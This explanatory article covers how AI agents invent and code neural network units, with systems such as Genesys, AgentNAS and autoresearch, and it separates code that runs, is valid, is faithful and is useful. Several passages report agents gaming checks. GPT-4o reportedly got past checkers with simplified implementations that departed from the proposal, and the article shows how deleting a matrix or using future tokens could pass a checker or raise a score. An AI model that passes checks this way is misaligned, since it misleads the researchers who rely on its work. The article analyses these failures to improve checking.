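# Agent-written code for new neural network units: how it is produced, checked and read

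## Neural network units and what a reliable implementation is

A neural network unit is a part of a neural network that has its own code and does a specific task, such as letting the words in a sentence influence one another or rescaling numbers to keep them in a workable range. For decades researchers designed such units by hand. Since about 2025, AI agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools such as a code interpreter, have also been inventing units and writing the code for them. An agent normally starts from a proposal, a text with equations or pseudocode that describes what the new unit should compute and why that might help. The resulting code can be judged reliable by at least four standards, and it can meet one while failing another.

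### A stack of identical blocks

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Every block runs the same code. The blocks differ only in their parameters, the numbers inside the code that training adjusts. In outline:

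```
X = embed(tokens)        # one vector per token
for block in blocks:     # same code, different parameters
    X = block(X)
scores = readout(X)      # a score for every possible next token
```

Here X is a tensor, a grid of numbers with several axes. Its shape is (batch, length, width), where batch is the number of sequences the model processes in parallel, length is the number of tokens in each sequence, and width is the number of values in each token's vector. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly ordinary model with 24 blocks and a width of 2,048 on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so X holds about 2.1 million numbers for a single sequence. A block has to return a tensor of the same shape it received, because the next block needs input of that shape. This also means a new block design can be swapped in without changing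 the rest of the model.

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each block contains two main units. Attention lets each position in the sequence use information from other positions, and the feed-forward layer then processes each position separately.

### A gated feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer makes a good specimen because it is so small. In its plain form it multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix W₁, sets every negative number in the result to zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix W₂ to get back to the original width:

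FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁) W₂

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the first half of this with a gate. The vector now goes through two matrices, W and V. One of the two results passes through a smooth function called Swish, which multiplies a number z by σ(z), where σ (the sigmoid) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The layer then multiplies the two results together, number by number:

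FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Where the gate is close to zero it suppresses the matching number from V, and where the gate is large it amplifies that number. This version goes by the name SwiGLU. In PyTorch, the usual programming library for neural networks, it takes about ten lines:

```python
class GatedFeedForward(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, width, hidden):
        super().__init__()
        self.W  = nn.Linear(width, hidden, bias=False)
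        self.V  = nn.Linear(width, hidden, bias=False)
        self.W2 = nn.Linear(hidden, width, bias=False)

    def forward(self, X):              # (batch, length, width)
        gate  = F.silu(self.W(X))      # silu is PyTorch's name for Swish
        value = self.V(X)              # (batch, length, hidden)
        return self.W2(gate * value)   # (batch, length, width)
```

The gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden size by a third to keep the comparison fair. At a width of 768, two matrices with a hidden size of 3,072 and three with a hidden size of 2,048 both have 4,718,592 parameters. An implementer who forgets this step gets a layer that is 50% larger and can't tell whether an improvement came from the gate or from the extra parameters.

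With sizes matched, the gate reduced prediction error. Shazeer measured this error as log-perplexity on text held back from training, and it fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts that major model families, including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, later adopted the layer. In the model that Zhao and colleagues trained, layers of this kind hold roughly 830 million of the 1.2 billion parameters. Shazeer did not explain why gating works and credited the results to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

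### How training uses the code

The forward pass runs the code from input to output. The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's predictions were from the tokens that actually came next. The backward pass then goes through the same operations in reverse to compute a gradient, which measures, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimizer adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. PyTorch derives the backward pass automatically from the forward code, so the class above has no backward function, and a mistake in the forward code can also make the gradients wrong.

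Pretraining is this cycle run over a very large body of text, and it is the part that needs the most computing. Each 1.2-billion-parameter run by Zhao and colleagues used about 23 billion tokens and took about 16 hours on eight AI processors. Commercial models need far more.

During pretraining, the model receives a whole sequence and predicts the next token at every position at once. Its predictions must be causal, meaning that the output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. Otherwise, the model could use the very token it is supposed to predict. The gated layer is causal because it never combines two positions. A variant that computed its gate from the average over the whole sequence would not be causal, even though its output would have the right shape.

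### Fixed menus and free code

Neural architecture search, which predates language models that can write network designs, uses an algorithm to look for a good combination of operations from a list that people fix in advance. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) gives its search eight options for each connection in an image network: four kinds of convolution (a filter that slides over the image), two kinds of pooling (which summarizes small neighborhoods), a plain copy, and no connection at all. Each connection begins as a weighted mixture of all eight. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the strongest options are kept at the end. Everything such a search can assemble will run, because people wrote the operations and made them fit together beforehand. But the search can't use an operation that isn't on the list. In the image cells that *DARTS* searches, each node adds its inputs, so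 the search could not have found the gated layer, which multiplies two learned branches, unless a person had first put multiplication on the list.

An agent that writes code has no such limit. It can multiply the branches or do anything else PyTorch allows. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, call the space it can reach "essentially unbounded". Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let one agent write and rewrite an image model's code over about a hundred experiments, without fixing the list of operations or the method of proposing them in advance.

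When agents write their own units instead of choosing from a menu that people have already checked, each new unit has to be checked individually. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues that current models still struggle to produce complex, valid designs reliably, and that they drift toward patterns common in their training data. It instead extracts modules from existing code and has the system rearrange them. In Jeong and colleagues' approach, a language model writes a new menu for each task, every item has to pass a validation check, and a conventional algorithm searches the combinations. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 11 agents arrange basic building blocks, alongside 20 agents that wrote new attention mechanisms and training scripts.

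### Genesys

The best-documented attempt to do this at scale is Genesys, which was built at the Allen Institute for AI and Dartmouth College and described in *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, June 2025). Its agents ran on GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, all from the second half of 2024. Genesys started from five human designs. In each round of its loop, one agent picks an earlier design and writes a proposal, usually for changing a single unit, and another agent reviews and scores it. If the score is high enough, further agents plan and write the code piece by piece. A checker program tests each piece, and a language model acting as observer rates its quality, novelty and fit to the proposal. Finished designs are then pretrained, a step called verification, first at 14 million parameters and then, for progressively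 fewer designs, at sizes up to 350 million. Their benchmark scores influence which designs the agents modify next. The experiments produced 1,162 new designs, of which 1,062 completed pretraining.

Those models are now two years old, so Genesys is a better guide to how such a pipeline works than to what agents can currently do. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) still used a similar sequence of proposal, review, implementation and training, this time with GPT-6 Astra, and 63 of 80 rounds ended with a trained and evaluated candidate.

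### Runs, valid, faithful, useful

Code *runs* if a computer can execute it from input to output without an error. It is *valid* if it passes every test of the checker in use. In Genesys, these tests include the backward pass, causality, parameters that do nothing, and a few steps of trial training. Code is *faithful* if it computes what the proposal describes, and *useful* if a model trained with it does better than a comparable model trained without it.

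An agent writing the gated layer might forget the multiplication, so that the last line reads `return self.W2(gate)`. The code runs and the output has the right shape, but the layer is not valid because V no longer affects the result. V therefore receives no gradient in the backward pass, and a third of the layer's parameters would keep their random starting values throughout pretraining. The Genesys checker looks for unused parameters like these, which Cheng and colleagues report as a common reason for generated code to fail.

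The quickest repair is to delete V. Every remaining parameter then receives a gradient, so the implementation is valid and passes the checker. But it is unfaithful, because the layer is no longer gated. It is now the plain version with Swish in place of ReLU, though the class may well still be named `GatedFeedForward`. Agents do make such repairs. Cheng and colleagues kept GPT-4o out of the coding role because it sometimes got past the checkers with a simplified implementation that departed from the proposal.

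No amount of running the code will expose that repair unless a test also draws on the proposal, because faithfulness is a relation between a program and a text. The same two-matrix layer would be perfectly faithful to a proposal to replace ReLU with Swish. (Shazeer tried that too. It scored 1.683 against 1.677 for ReLU, a difference within the variation between repeated runs.)

Evidence from a related task, turning published machine-learning papers into code, suggests that this gap is wide. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 212 such tasks on which the best model got 37.3% right. Of the errors, 58.6% were programs that ran but implemented the wrong algorithm or behavior. Models have improved a good deal since those tests, so the success rate is surely out of date. The makeup of the errors is more informative, because a wrong algorithm is harder to notice than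 a crash. For this reason, *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a similar benchmark, supplements its unit tests with a language-model judge that compares the code with a correct solution. A newly invented unit has no existing correct solution, so a judge would have only the proposal to check the code against.

A correctly implemented unit may still bring no improvement because the idea behind it doesn't help. For example, an agent could replace Swish in the gate with GELU, a curve of much the same shape, by changing one word. Zhao and colleagues trained this variant at 1.2 billion parameters, and its average benchmark accuracy was 0.4834, against 0.4829 for the original. That difference is smaller than the variation of about 0.002 they saw when retraining the original from different random starting points. This is the normal outcome. Narang and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Do Transformer Modifications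 Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, that many published changes to the transformer brought no improvement in their setting. Of the 19 changes that Zhao and colleagues compared with their baseline, two cleared a strict statistical threshold, and one of those two then failed to train stably at 3 billion parameters. Whether a change is useful always depends on the model's size, the training recipe and the tests used.

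An implementation can get a good benchmark score without meeting the earlier standards. If the agent keeps all three matrices and the multiplication but calls the sigmoid where the proposal specified Swish, the layer still runs and should pass the checker. Shazeer also trained this version, under the older name GLU, and it reached 1.663, worse than SwiGLU's 1.636 but better than the plain layer's 1.677. A researcher who saw only that score would conclude that the proposal had worked and credit the gain to Swish, which the code never calls.

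## Specifying a unit before any code is written

We can check whether code is faithful to a proposal only if the proposal was written first. Before an agent writes any code, someone has to decide the unit's inputs and outputs, what it should compute, and how much of the existing design the agent may change. Genesys fixed all of this in advance. Other systems leave more of it open, which gives the agent more freedom but makes the result harder to check.

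### One interface for every unit

Every unit in Genesys has the same type, whatever it does:

(X, Z) → (X, Z)

X is the tensor of token vectors, or embeddings, that passes from block to block. Z is a dictionary, a collection of named values, and it holds anything else that units need to share, such as a memory state or a cache. All units inherit from a base class that enforces the type. Simplified, it looks like this:

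```python
class Unit(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, X, **Z):
        assert X.dim() == 3 and X.shape[-1] == self.width
        wanted = {k: Z[k] for k in Z if k in self.argument_names}
        Y, Z_new = self._forward(X, **wanted)   # the agent writes _forward
        assert Y.shape == X.shape
        Z.update(Z_new)                         # adds or overwrites entries
        return Y, Z
```

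The agent writes `_forward`, which receives only the entries of Z that it lists as arguments. Z is empty before the first block and then passes through every block in order, so a unit in block 1 can write a value that a unit in block 20 reads. A unit that reads such a value also has to work in the first block, where the entry may not exist yet.

A unit must return as many numbers per token in X as it receives. The gated feed-forward layer qualifies because it takes 768 numbers per token and returns 768. Its first matrix, W, does not qualify on its own because it returns 2,048, so it has to stay inside the layer's code or pass its result on through Z. If two units use the same name for an entry in Z, they will overwrite each other's values, and the base class will not raise an error.

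Because every unit has the same type, any unit can replace any other and the tensors will still fit. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a design derived from RWKV6, a modern recurrent network, in which the agents replaced the feed-forward unit with a new unit named SpectralAdaptiveRWKV6Attention. The interface allows this swap whether or not it is a good idea.

### What a proposal has to contain

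A Genesys proposal follows a fixed outline. The proposing agent explains the problem and the related work, argues mathematically or logically that the change should help, and names the single unit it wants to modify. It then gives formulas for the new unit, pseudocode for that unit and any smaller units inside it, and steps for fitting the new unit into the existing block. The formulas and pseudocode matter most later, because they are specific enough to compare with code.

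A proposal's formula and pseudocode can disagree. If the formula defines a gate with Swish but the pseudocode calls the sigmoid, no implementation can match both. Genesys has no program that looks for such conflicts. It relies on the reviewing agent, whose instructions include pointing out missing or ambiguous parts.

The reviewer gives each proposal a score from 0 to 5, and the pass mark is 4. Cheng and colleagues set it that high because the models tended to review favorably even when instructed to be strict. The median score was 4.2. GPT-4o used only five different scores across the experiment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never went below 3. Among the designs that were trained, the score had almost no correlation with benchmark results. Rejected proposals were never trained, so the review may still have removed some bad ideas. A passing score is therefore weak evidence that an idea will work,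 and the text is the more dependable product of this stage.

### A block as a tree of units

A unit can call smaller units, so a block forms a tree. The transformer block that Genesys starts from has five units:

```
GPT                               # the root: runs the whole block
├── RMSNorm                       # rescales each token's vector
├── MHA                           # multi-head attention
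│   └── RotaryPositionalEmbedding # tells attention where each token is
└── GatedMLP                      # the gated feed-forward layer
```

The root's own code is short. It normalizes X, applies attention and adds the result back to X, then does the same with the feed-forward layer. The agents' designs also have a median of five units. The tree lets Genesys generate and retry code one unit at a time, and gives later readers named parts to examine.

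A search over trees might miss good blocks that do not divide into units. Cheng and colleagues answer this with a theorem. Write Σ for the pair (X, Z). Take any programming language in which doing nothing counts as a Σ → Σ program, and in which running one such program after another gives a further one. Then every program P: Σ → Σ in that language has a finite unit tree. By definition, each node of this tree is a Σ → Σ program, each leaf is either "atomic" or does nothing, and each inner node amounts to its children run in sequence:

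P = P₁ ∘ P₂ ∘ … ∘ Pₖ

The proof is an induction. If P is atomic or does nothing, a single node is its tree. Otherwise P splits into P₁ to Pₖ, each of these has a tree by the same argument, and a new root labeled P joins the trees together. The text of a program is finite, so the splitting has to end. (Strictly, this needs every part to be shorter than the whole. Otherwise one could split P into P and a program that does nothing, and repeat that forever.)

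A transformer block is not obviously a sequence, because it adds its input back in after each step. Z takes care of that. One step can save a copy of X in Z, the next two can normalize and apply attention, and a fourth can add the saved copy back. For functions of other types, Cheng and colleagues use a device they call lifting. Given a function Q from type A to type B, with an encoder that packs each type into Σ and a decoder that unpacks it again, they define

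Q̃(s) = Enc_B(Q(Dec_A(s)))

which runs from Σ to Σ, so the theorem applies to it.

The weakness is that the definition includes no test for whether a module is "atomic". Cheng and colleagues let a designer treat a module as atomic simply because the search should not change it. A block written as 200 undivided lines therefore satisfies the theorem as a tree with one node. A designer can also keep splitting a block down to individual operations, but the unit tree then degenerates into an ordinary syntax tree, as the paper notes. The theorem establishes that searching over unit trees excludes no block of the right type, but it doesn't guarantee that a block's tree is informative, and the proof doesn't show where to divide the block.

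The names of the units that agents divided their designs into seem to carry some information about performance, but not much. Cheng and colleagues described each trained design only by a list of its units, then had a simple classifier predict which of four bands its average benchmark score fell into. The classifier was right for 62% of the 212 designs it had not seen, while always guessing the most common band would have been right for 55%. It identified none of the eight designs in the top band.

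### Mutation, crossover and starting from scratch

The tree also lets Genesys limit how much an agent may change. For each new design, the system picks one of three operations at random.

- **Mutation** (probability 0.75) starts from one earlier design. The proposing agent selects a unit below the root and may rewrite it along with everything under it. The other units stay as they are.
- **Crossover** (0.2) starts from two designs. The agents write a new root and build the block from the parents' units, and their instructions discourage brand-new ones.
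- **Design from scratch** (0.05) fixes nothing except the interface.

Crossover becomes available only after 20 rounds and design from scratch after 30. The heavy weighting toward mutation is meant to keep edits local, with "a controllable step size" in the prompt's wording, so that people can later trace an improvement to the change that caused it. In the tree above, a mutation of GatedMLP can't change attention, while a mutation of MHA may also replace the positional embedding beneath it.

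### A scaffold with slots

AgentNAS, built by Jeong and colleagues, lets the model search freely at first and restricts the search afterward. In the first phase, a planning agent proposes complete networks, up to eight at a time, and a coding agent implements them. AgentNAS trains each network for 30% of its planned schedule and returns the scores to the planning agent. This repeats for at most 160 attempts. The system then trains the best eight networks in full and keeps the top performer, called the seed.

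In the second phase, a model rewrites the seed as a scaffold, a copy of the network with named slots in place of some parts. The scaffold can have up to 20 slots, each with up to eight alternatives. The model is instructed to list the seed's own part first in every slot, and to include one alternative that passes its input through unchanged and one that outputs only zeros, so that the search can test whether a part is necessary. In the third phase, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm tries combinations by changing one or two slots at a time. Twenty full slots would allow 8²⁰ networks, or about a billion billion, of which the algorithm trains at most 160.

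Each alternative is a self-contained class that must pass a validation check before the search begins. If it fails, the coding agent receives the error message and tries again, up to ten times. The agent is told to fix bugs without changing the design, but Jeong and colleagues describe no test that would catch a repair that changed it. Some seeds are long flat lists of operations, which an agent first regroups into larger modules. The regrouped network should compute exactly what the original did, and a program tests this by copying the original's parameters into it and comparing the outputs. A newly invented alternative has no original to compare with, so it can't be tested this way.

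The regrouping step also provides evidence on where to cut the network, which the unit-tree theorem leaves open. Dividing the network was legitimate with or without regrouping, but the search improved on the seed only with it. On CIFAR-100, a standard image-recognition task, the seed had an error of 16.7%. The search ended at 18.2% when the model cut the ungrouped seed into slots, and at 15.5% when the same seed was regrouped into modules. On a second image task, CIFARTile, the seed's error was 11.2%, and the search ended at 14.8% without regrouping and 8.5% with it.

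### What AgentNAS achieved, and where it failed

Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, from recognizing hand gestures in muscle signals to finding cosmic-ray streaks in telescope images. None involved pretraining a language model. On 11 of the 17, AgentNAS beat the published results, including those of networks experts had designed for the task. The main results come from one run per task, and the published results come from papers with different training procedures.

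The first phase seems to be responsible for most of the success, because the seeds alone beat the best published result on 10 tasks. To measure what the slot search added, Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks ten times each. The search reduced average error by a statistically significant amount on three tasks: from 47.4% to 45.2% on Spherical (images projected onto a sphere), from 10.3% to 9.1% on CIFARTile, and from 36.6% to 34.6% on Chesseract (predicting the result of a chess endgame). Average error rose slightly on the other three.

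The alternatives the model puts in the slots matter more than how the algorithm searches them. Picking combinations at random did about as well as evolution, with each ahead on three of the six tasks. On Darcy Flow, a fluid-flow problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled the slots for the network's most important layers with alternatives that all mixed information in the same way, so the search could not change how those layers mixed it. Claude Opus 4.6 included one that worked differently, which the search selected, and the result improved.

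The specification also includes what the model is told about the task, and more information does not always help. The benchmark's rules hid the subject of seven of the tasks, so the model saw little more than the data and its shapes. Jeong and colleagues reran four of these with the subject revealed. On MultNIST, where the answer depends on multiplying three handwritten digits, error dropped from 3.5% to 1.0%. On Chesseract, it rose from 31.4% to 35.3% because the model skipped most of its data analysis and went straight to designs it associated with chess.

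All five models that Jeong and colleagues tried could produce good seeds, but two had trouble building a usable set of slots. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on Darcy Flow, where the search spaces it built around its best-developed seed repeatedly failed validation. The open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced defective alternatives on two tasks. Error rose from 2.4% for the seed to 52.9% after the search on Language, which asks which of ten languages some encoded words come from, and from 11.1% to 23.3% on CIFARTile. The after-search figures exclude the seed itself, which a user could have kept. Haiku's failure was less harmful because validation caught it. Qwen's alternatives must have passed validation, since the search doesn't start until they do. GPT-5.4 and the two larger Claude models had no failures of this kind.

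### Editing the whole training file

Autoresearch, a small project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in early 2026, does not use units. A person writes instructions in `program.md`, `prepare.py` loads the data, and the agent edits the third file, `train.py`. According to techntrek (2026), the agent may not change any other file, install new packages or alter the evaluation. But `train.py` contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, so the agent can change almost everything else.

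Every experiment trains for five minutes. The score is bits per byte on validation text that the model has not trained on:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ of the probability given to each correct token) / (number of bytes in the text)

A lower score is better, and dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps scores comparable even if the agent changes the vocabulary. According to *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), the agent commits the change if the score improves and otherwise reverts to the previous version. The commits collect on a branch in git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, according to Karpathy's announcement as quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*.

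Jain and colleagues argue that the fixed time makes any two designs directly comparable. That holds if the aim is the best model after five minutes on one particular processor. The comparison is less fair to a new unit, because its first implementation is often slow. Slow code processes fewer tokens in five minutes, and a good design can lose for that reason alone.

### One idea under three specifications

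Suppose an agent wants to replace Swish in the gated feed-forward layer with a curve whose shape the model learns.

In Genesys this is a mutation of GatedMLP. The agent has to write down the formula and the reasons for it, the checker tests the new unit both alone and inside the full block, and the record links the result to its parent design, proposal and review. The agent can't adjust the training in response to the training curve. Cheng and colleagues fixed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, for each model size, so a unit that needs a smaller one will look worse than it is. The comparison with the parent is also imperfect. Genesys keeps every model within 20% of a reference size by changing the number or width of its blocks, so a unit with many more parameters may end up in a shallower network.

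In AgentNAS the curve could be one alternative in a slot. The search can test it next to different neighbors and at five learning rates, from a quarter of the seed's rate to four times that rate. If it wins, the difference from the seed is a short, readable list of slot choices. Each alternative comes with a description instead of a full proposal, so there is much less reasoning to read than in Genesys. The alternative is also hard to reuse, because its dimensions are written into the code and it fits only the network it came from, whereas a Genesys unit takes the width as an argument.

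In autoresearch the agent edits a few lines and runs the file. It can retune the learning rate, add layers and change the batch size in the same step in response to the new curve. The AgentNAS planner has similar freedom while it looks for a seed, because it proposes training settings along with each network, but the slot search that follows can adjust only the learning rate. Autoresearch tests a unit only by whether it crashes and how it scores. Although the evaluation is protected, it runs model code that the agent wrote, so a unit that used future tokens would get an excellent score and the agent would commit it.

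The git history records every changed line, but it doesn't separate the changes by purpose. The best configuration that Jain and colleagues list combines new optimizer settings, a normalization step inside attention, a different schedule for limiting gradients, and two extra layers. Their scores are doubtful because they report fine-tuning a Claude model whose weights are not public, but one would expect a mixture like this when an agent may edit everything at once. To find out whether the learned curve contributed anything, someone would have to remove it, keep the other edits, and retrain the model.

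## Writing the code one unit at a time

After a proposal passes review, Genesys turns it into code one unit at a time. Its agents test each new unit inside the complete block and keep it if it passes, so they do not lose the first three units if they make a mistake in the fourth. Cheng and colleagues support this procedure with a calculation and an experiment. The calculation shows an advantage only for models that fail fairly often, and the advantage in the experiment is less clear once costs are included.

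### The planner, the coder and the observer

Three agents share the work. In outline, the loop looks like this:

```python
to_write = [first_unit]
while to_write:
    unit, plan = planner(tree, to_write, proposal)
    for step in range(5):
        code, children = coder(unit, plan, proposal, feedback)
        trial = tree.with_unit(unit, code, placeholders=children)
        if checker(trial) and observer(code, proposal) > 3:
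            tree = trial                  # keep the new unit
            to_write.remove(unit)
            to_write.extend(children)
            break
    else:
        give_up_for_now()                 # five failures in a row
```

In a mutation, the list starts with the unit that the proposal selected for change. In a crossover or a design from scratch, it starts with the root of an empty tree.

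The planner reads the proposal, its review and the tree so far, then picks a unit and writes instructions for the coder. Its prompt forbids it from including exact implementation details because they might mislead the coder. The coder fills in a template with three parts: the unit's class, at least one test for the unit, and a list of its children, the smaller units it will call. For each child, the coder states a name, what the child must do, and which entries of the shared dictionary Z it reads and writes. The coder can write the children in the same response or leave them for later. It can also name an existing unit as a child, which requires no new code.

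Until a child unit has code, the system replaces it with a placeholder that returns X and Z unchanged, so the block can run from the first step. Once the coder writes the unit, the checker tests it and the observer scores it from 1 to 5. If either rejects it, the tree reverts to its last accepted state and the coder tries again using both reports. After five failures, the agents drop the attempt and return to the proposal later. After five such attempts, Genesys abandons the proposal as "unimplementable".

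Placeholders have a drawback. Suppose the coder is replacing Swish in the gated feed-forward layer with a learned curve. It writes the layer first and declares the curve as a child. The gate is too wide to pass as X, so the layer must store it in Z and read the result from there. While the child is a placeholder, there is no result to read. The coder's instructions call for a default value when this happens, and plain Swish would be a natural choice.

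Once the layer passes, the coder can't edit it while writing the curve. If the curve's code stores its result under a slightly different name from the one the layer reads, the layer will keep using Swish and the block will run without an error. The checker should still catch this, because the curve's parameters would have no effect on the output. That check can't catch the same mistake in a child without parameters, such as a fixed rescaling. The planner can send the coder back to an accepted unit, but only after someone notices that it needs work.

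### How many calls it takes

The calculation compares two ways of getting a valid block out of a model that sometimes fails. Suppose a call succeeds with probability p, and let E be the expected number of calls until the first success. One call is always necessary, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the process starts again, so

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

Suppose the block has N parts, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. A call that writes the whole block gets all N parts right with probability pᴺ, so the model needs 1/pᴺ calls on average. If it instead writes one part per call and keeps every part that passes, it needs an average of 1/p calls for each part and N/p for the whole block.

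For a block of five units, the median in Genesys, the two formulas give these numbers:

| Chance of getting one unit right | Calls when writing the whole block | Calls when writing unit by unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 412 | 16.7 |
| 0.50 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.67 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.90 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 1.05 | 5.05 |

The two methods break even when 1/pᴺ = N/p, or pᴺ⁻¹ = 1/N. This gives p = 5^(−1/4), or about 0.67, for five units, about 0.77 for ten and about 0.85 for twenty.

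Cheng and colleagues describe the saving as exponential, which is correct when the number of units grows and p, the chance of getting each unit right, stays fixed. But between 2024 and 2026, mainly p changed. When p is 0.9, a model needs fewer calls on average to write a five-unit block in one go, starting over whenever it fails, than to write each unit separately. Writing the units separately would save calls only if the block had at least 35 of them.

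However, calls do not all cost the same. A call that writes five units produces about five times as much code as a call that writes one. If only output counted, writing unit by unit would be cheaper at every p below 1. At p = 0.9, it would take 5.6 units of written code, against 8.5 for writing the whole block at once. But every call also includes the proposal, its review, the plan and the existing code as input, and Genesys runs a planner and an observer as well. The paper's refined formula includes these input tokens but gives no values for them. If a whole-block call costs r times as much as a single-unit call, the break-even point becomes (r/N)^(1/(N−1)), which is 0.84 for five units and r = 2.5.

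The assumption of independence is harder to defend. A coder that has just read an error message is more likely to succeed than one starting from scratch, and it can use the message to repair a whole block just as it can a single unit. The formula 1/pᴺ instead assumes that the coder throws away the whole block whenever one part fails, which few programmers would do. Parts also tend to succeed or fail together, since the same misunderstanding of a proposal can spoil all of them. If the model gets either all five units right or all five wrong, the whole block takes 1/p calls, which is 2 instead of 32 at p = 0.5. If a proposal contradicts itself, no number of calls will help, so it makes sense to limit retries.

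When calls are limited, the two methods should be compared by their chance of success within the limit. At p = 0.5, with up to five tries for each of five units, a model writing one unit at a time completes the block 85% of the time. If it wrote the whole block in each call, with the same maximum of 25 calls, it would succeed 55% of the time. Unit-by-unit writing therefore has a clear advantage for a model of that strength, though a smaller one than the expected 32 calls against 10 suggests.

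### The test on 100 proposals

To measure what each part of the procedure contributes, Cheng and colleagues took 100 proposals from their main run and had six versions of the system implement them. Five versions lacked at least one component, and the simplest was a coder alone with a direct prompt. The cost column has no stated unit but is presumably in dollars, like the paper's other design costs. The cost per valid design is the average cost divided by the valid share.

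| Version | Valid | Attempts | Cost | Cost per valid design | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 2.6 | 15.0 | 16.3 | 181 |
| Whole block at once | 73% | 3.0 | 7.9 | 10.8 | 75 |
| No planner | 91% | 2.6 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 218 |
| No observer | 89% | 2.6 | 12.1 | 13.6 | 211 |
| No checker | 30% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 167 |
| Coder alone | 6% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 49 |

In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues emphasize the gap of about 86 percentage points between the full system and direct prompting, but that gap combines several changes. The lone coder had no checker to reject its work, so it rarely tried again, averaging 1.1 attempts. The effect of writing unit by unit is the difference between 92% and 73%, because the version that wrote whole blocks still had the planner, the observer and the checker, and could still retry. That 19-point difference on 100 proposals is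 too large to be chance, though the differences of one point for the planner and three for the observer could easily be due to chance.

The checker matters most. Without it, validity fell to 30%, even though the agents still planned, wrote unit by unit and reviewed one another's code. Having the observer read the code was evidently a poor substitute for running it. Removing the observer saved about a fifth of the cost and hardly changed validity. But the observer's main purpose is to judge the code's quality and fit to the proposal, which this experiment didn't measure.

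The ranking nearly reverses on cost alone. The lone coder cost about 5 dollars per valid design, and the full system cost about 16. The 5-dollar figure is imprecise because it rests on six valid designs and a rounded cost of 0.3, but it's unlikely to be off by a factor of three. If valid code were the only goal, the cheapest approach would have been to prompt the model repeatedly and discard the failures.

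However, Cheng and colleagues report that the simpler versions of the system often produced trivial designs, such as basic convolutional networks. The lone coder's programs averaged 49 lines and the whole-block version's averaged 75, compared with 181 for the full system and 220 for the human designs in the reference library. Length is a crude measure of substance, but the gap suggests that part of the apparent success of whole-block writing came from attempting simpler designs. Short programs are easier to get right all at once, and a checker that tests only for validity will accept them.

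The paper contains a formula that makes the trade-off explicit. Let Q be the chance that a valid design improves on earlier ones, V the chance that an attempt yields a valid design, c the cost of an attempt and B the budget. The expected number of improvements is then

Y = Q · V · B / c.

Cheng and colleagues use this to argue for a few careful designs over many cheap ones. By their figures, V/c is 0.061 for the full system and 0.2 for the lone coder, so the full system comes out ahead only if its valid designs are at least 3.3 times as likely to be improvements. That is quite plausible when the alternative is a basic convolutional network, but the experiment did not test it. Training costs also favor the careful approach. Every valid design goes on to pretraining, and when that costs much more than writing the code, avoiding a wasted training run matters much more than saving 11 dollars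 on generation.

These percentages are also a flawed measure of reliability, because in the full system the checker both sends error reports to the coder and decides at the end which designs count as valid. A coder that can revise its work against a test will do better on that test than one that never sees the results. The gain from 30% to 92% is real, since code that crashes is useless. But code with a fault that the checker can't detect counts as valid in every row of the table, and several rounds of revision don't remove the fault.

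The main run provides a partial, independent test of the checker, because training exposes some faults that the checker misses. Of all design sessions, 84.0% ended with a trained model, 6.3% failed while the agents were still designing, and 9.7% produced code that passed the checker but failed during training or evaluation. About one in ten accepted designs was therefore unusable.

### Attempts and costs in the main run

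In Cheng and colleagues' main run, a proposal took 2.65 attempts on average. Each attempt took about three rounds of the loop, and each round took 3.7 coding steps on average, with a median of five. The coder is limited to five steps per round, so at least half of the rounds reached the limit. A typical step produced about 90 lines of code.

If the steps were independent, a success rate of roughly 15% per step would produce that average and that median. This rate is not quite the p of the calculation, because a step often covers more than one unit and has to satisfy both judges. But it is so far below 0.67 that it seems safe to conclude that the models of late 2024 needed to work in small pieces.

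The average design cost $28.63 in model calls, $22.54 for code and $6.09 for the proposal. The medians were much lower, at $16.90 in total and $10.48 for code, so a minority of difficult designs accounted for much of the spending. At the average cost, the 1,162 designs would total about $33,000, excluding training.

A design's cost had almost no correlation (0.04) with its fitness, the average benchmark score by which Genesys ranks designs. This fits poorly with the paper's argument that working in steps improves quality because the model uses more tokens on drafts and corrections. Designs that went through many corrections were presumably also harder, which could hide a benefit, but nothing in the data supports the argument's premise that quality rises with the number of tokens.

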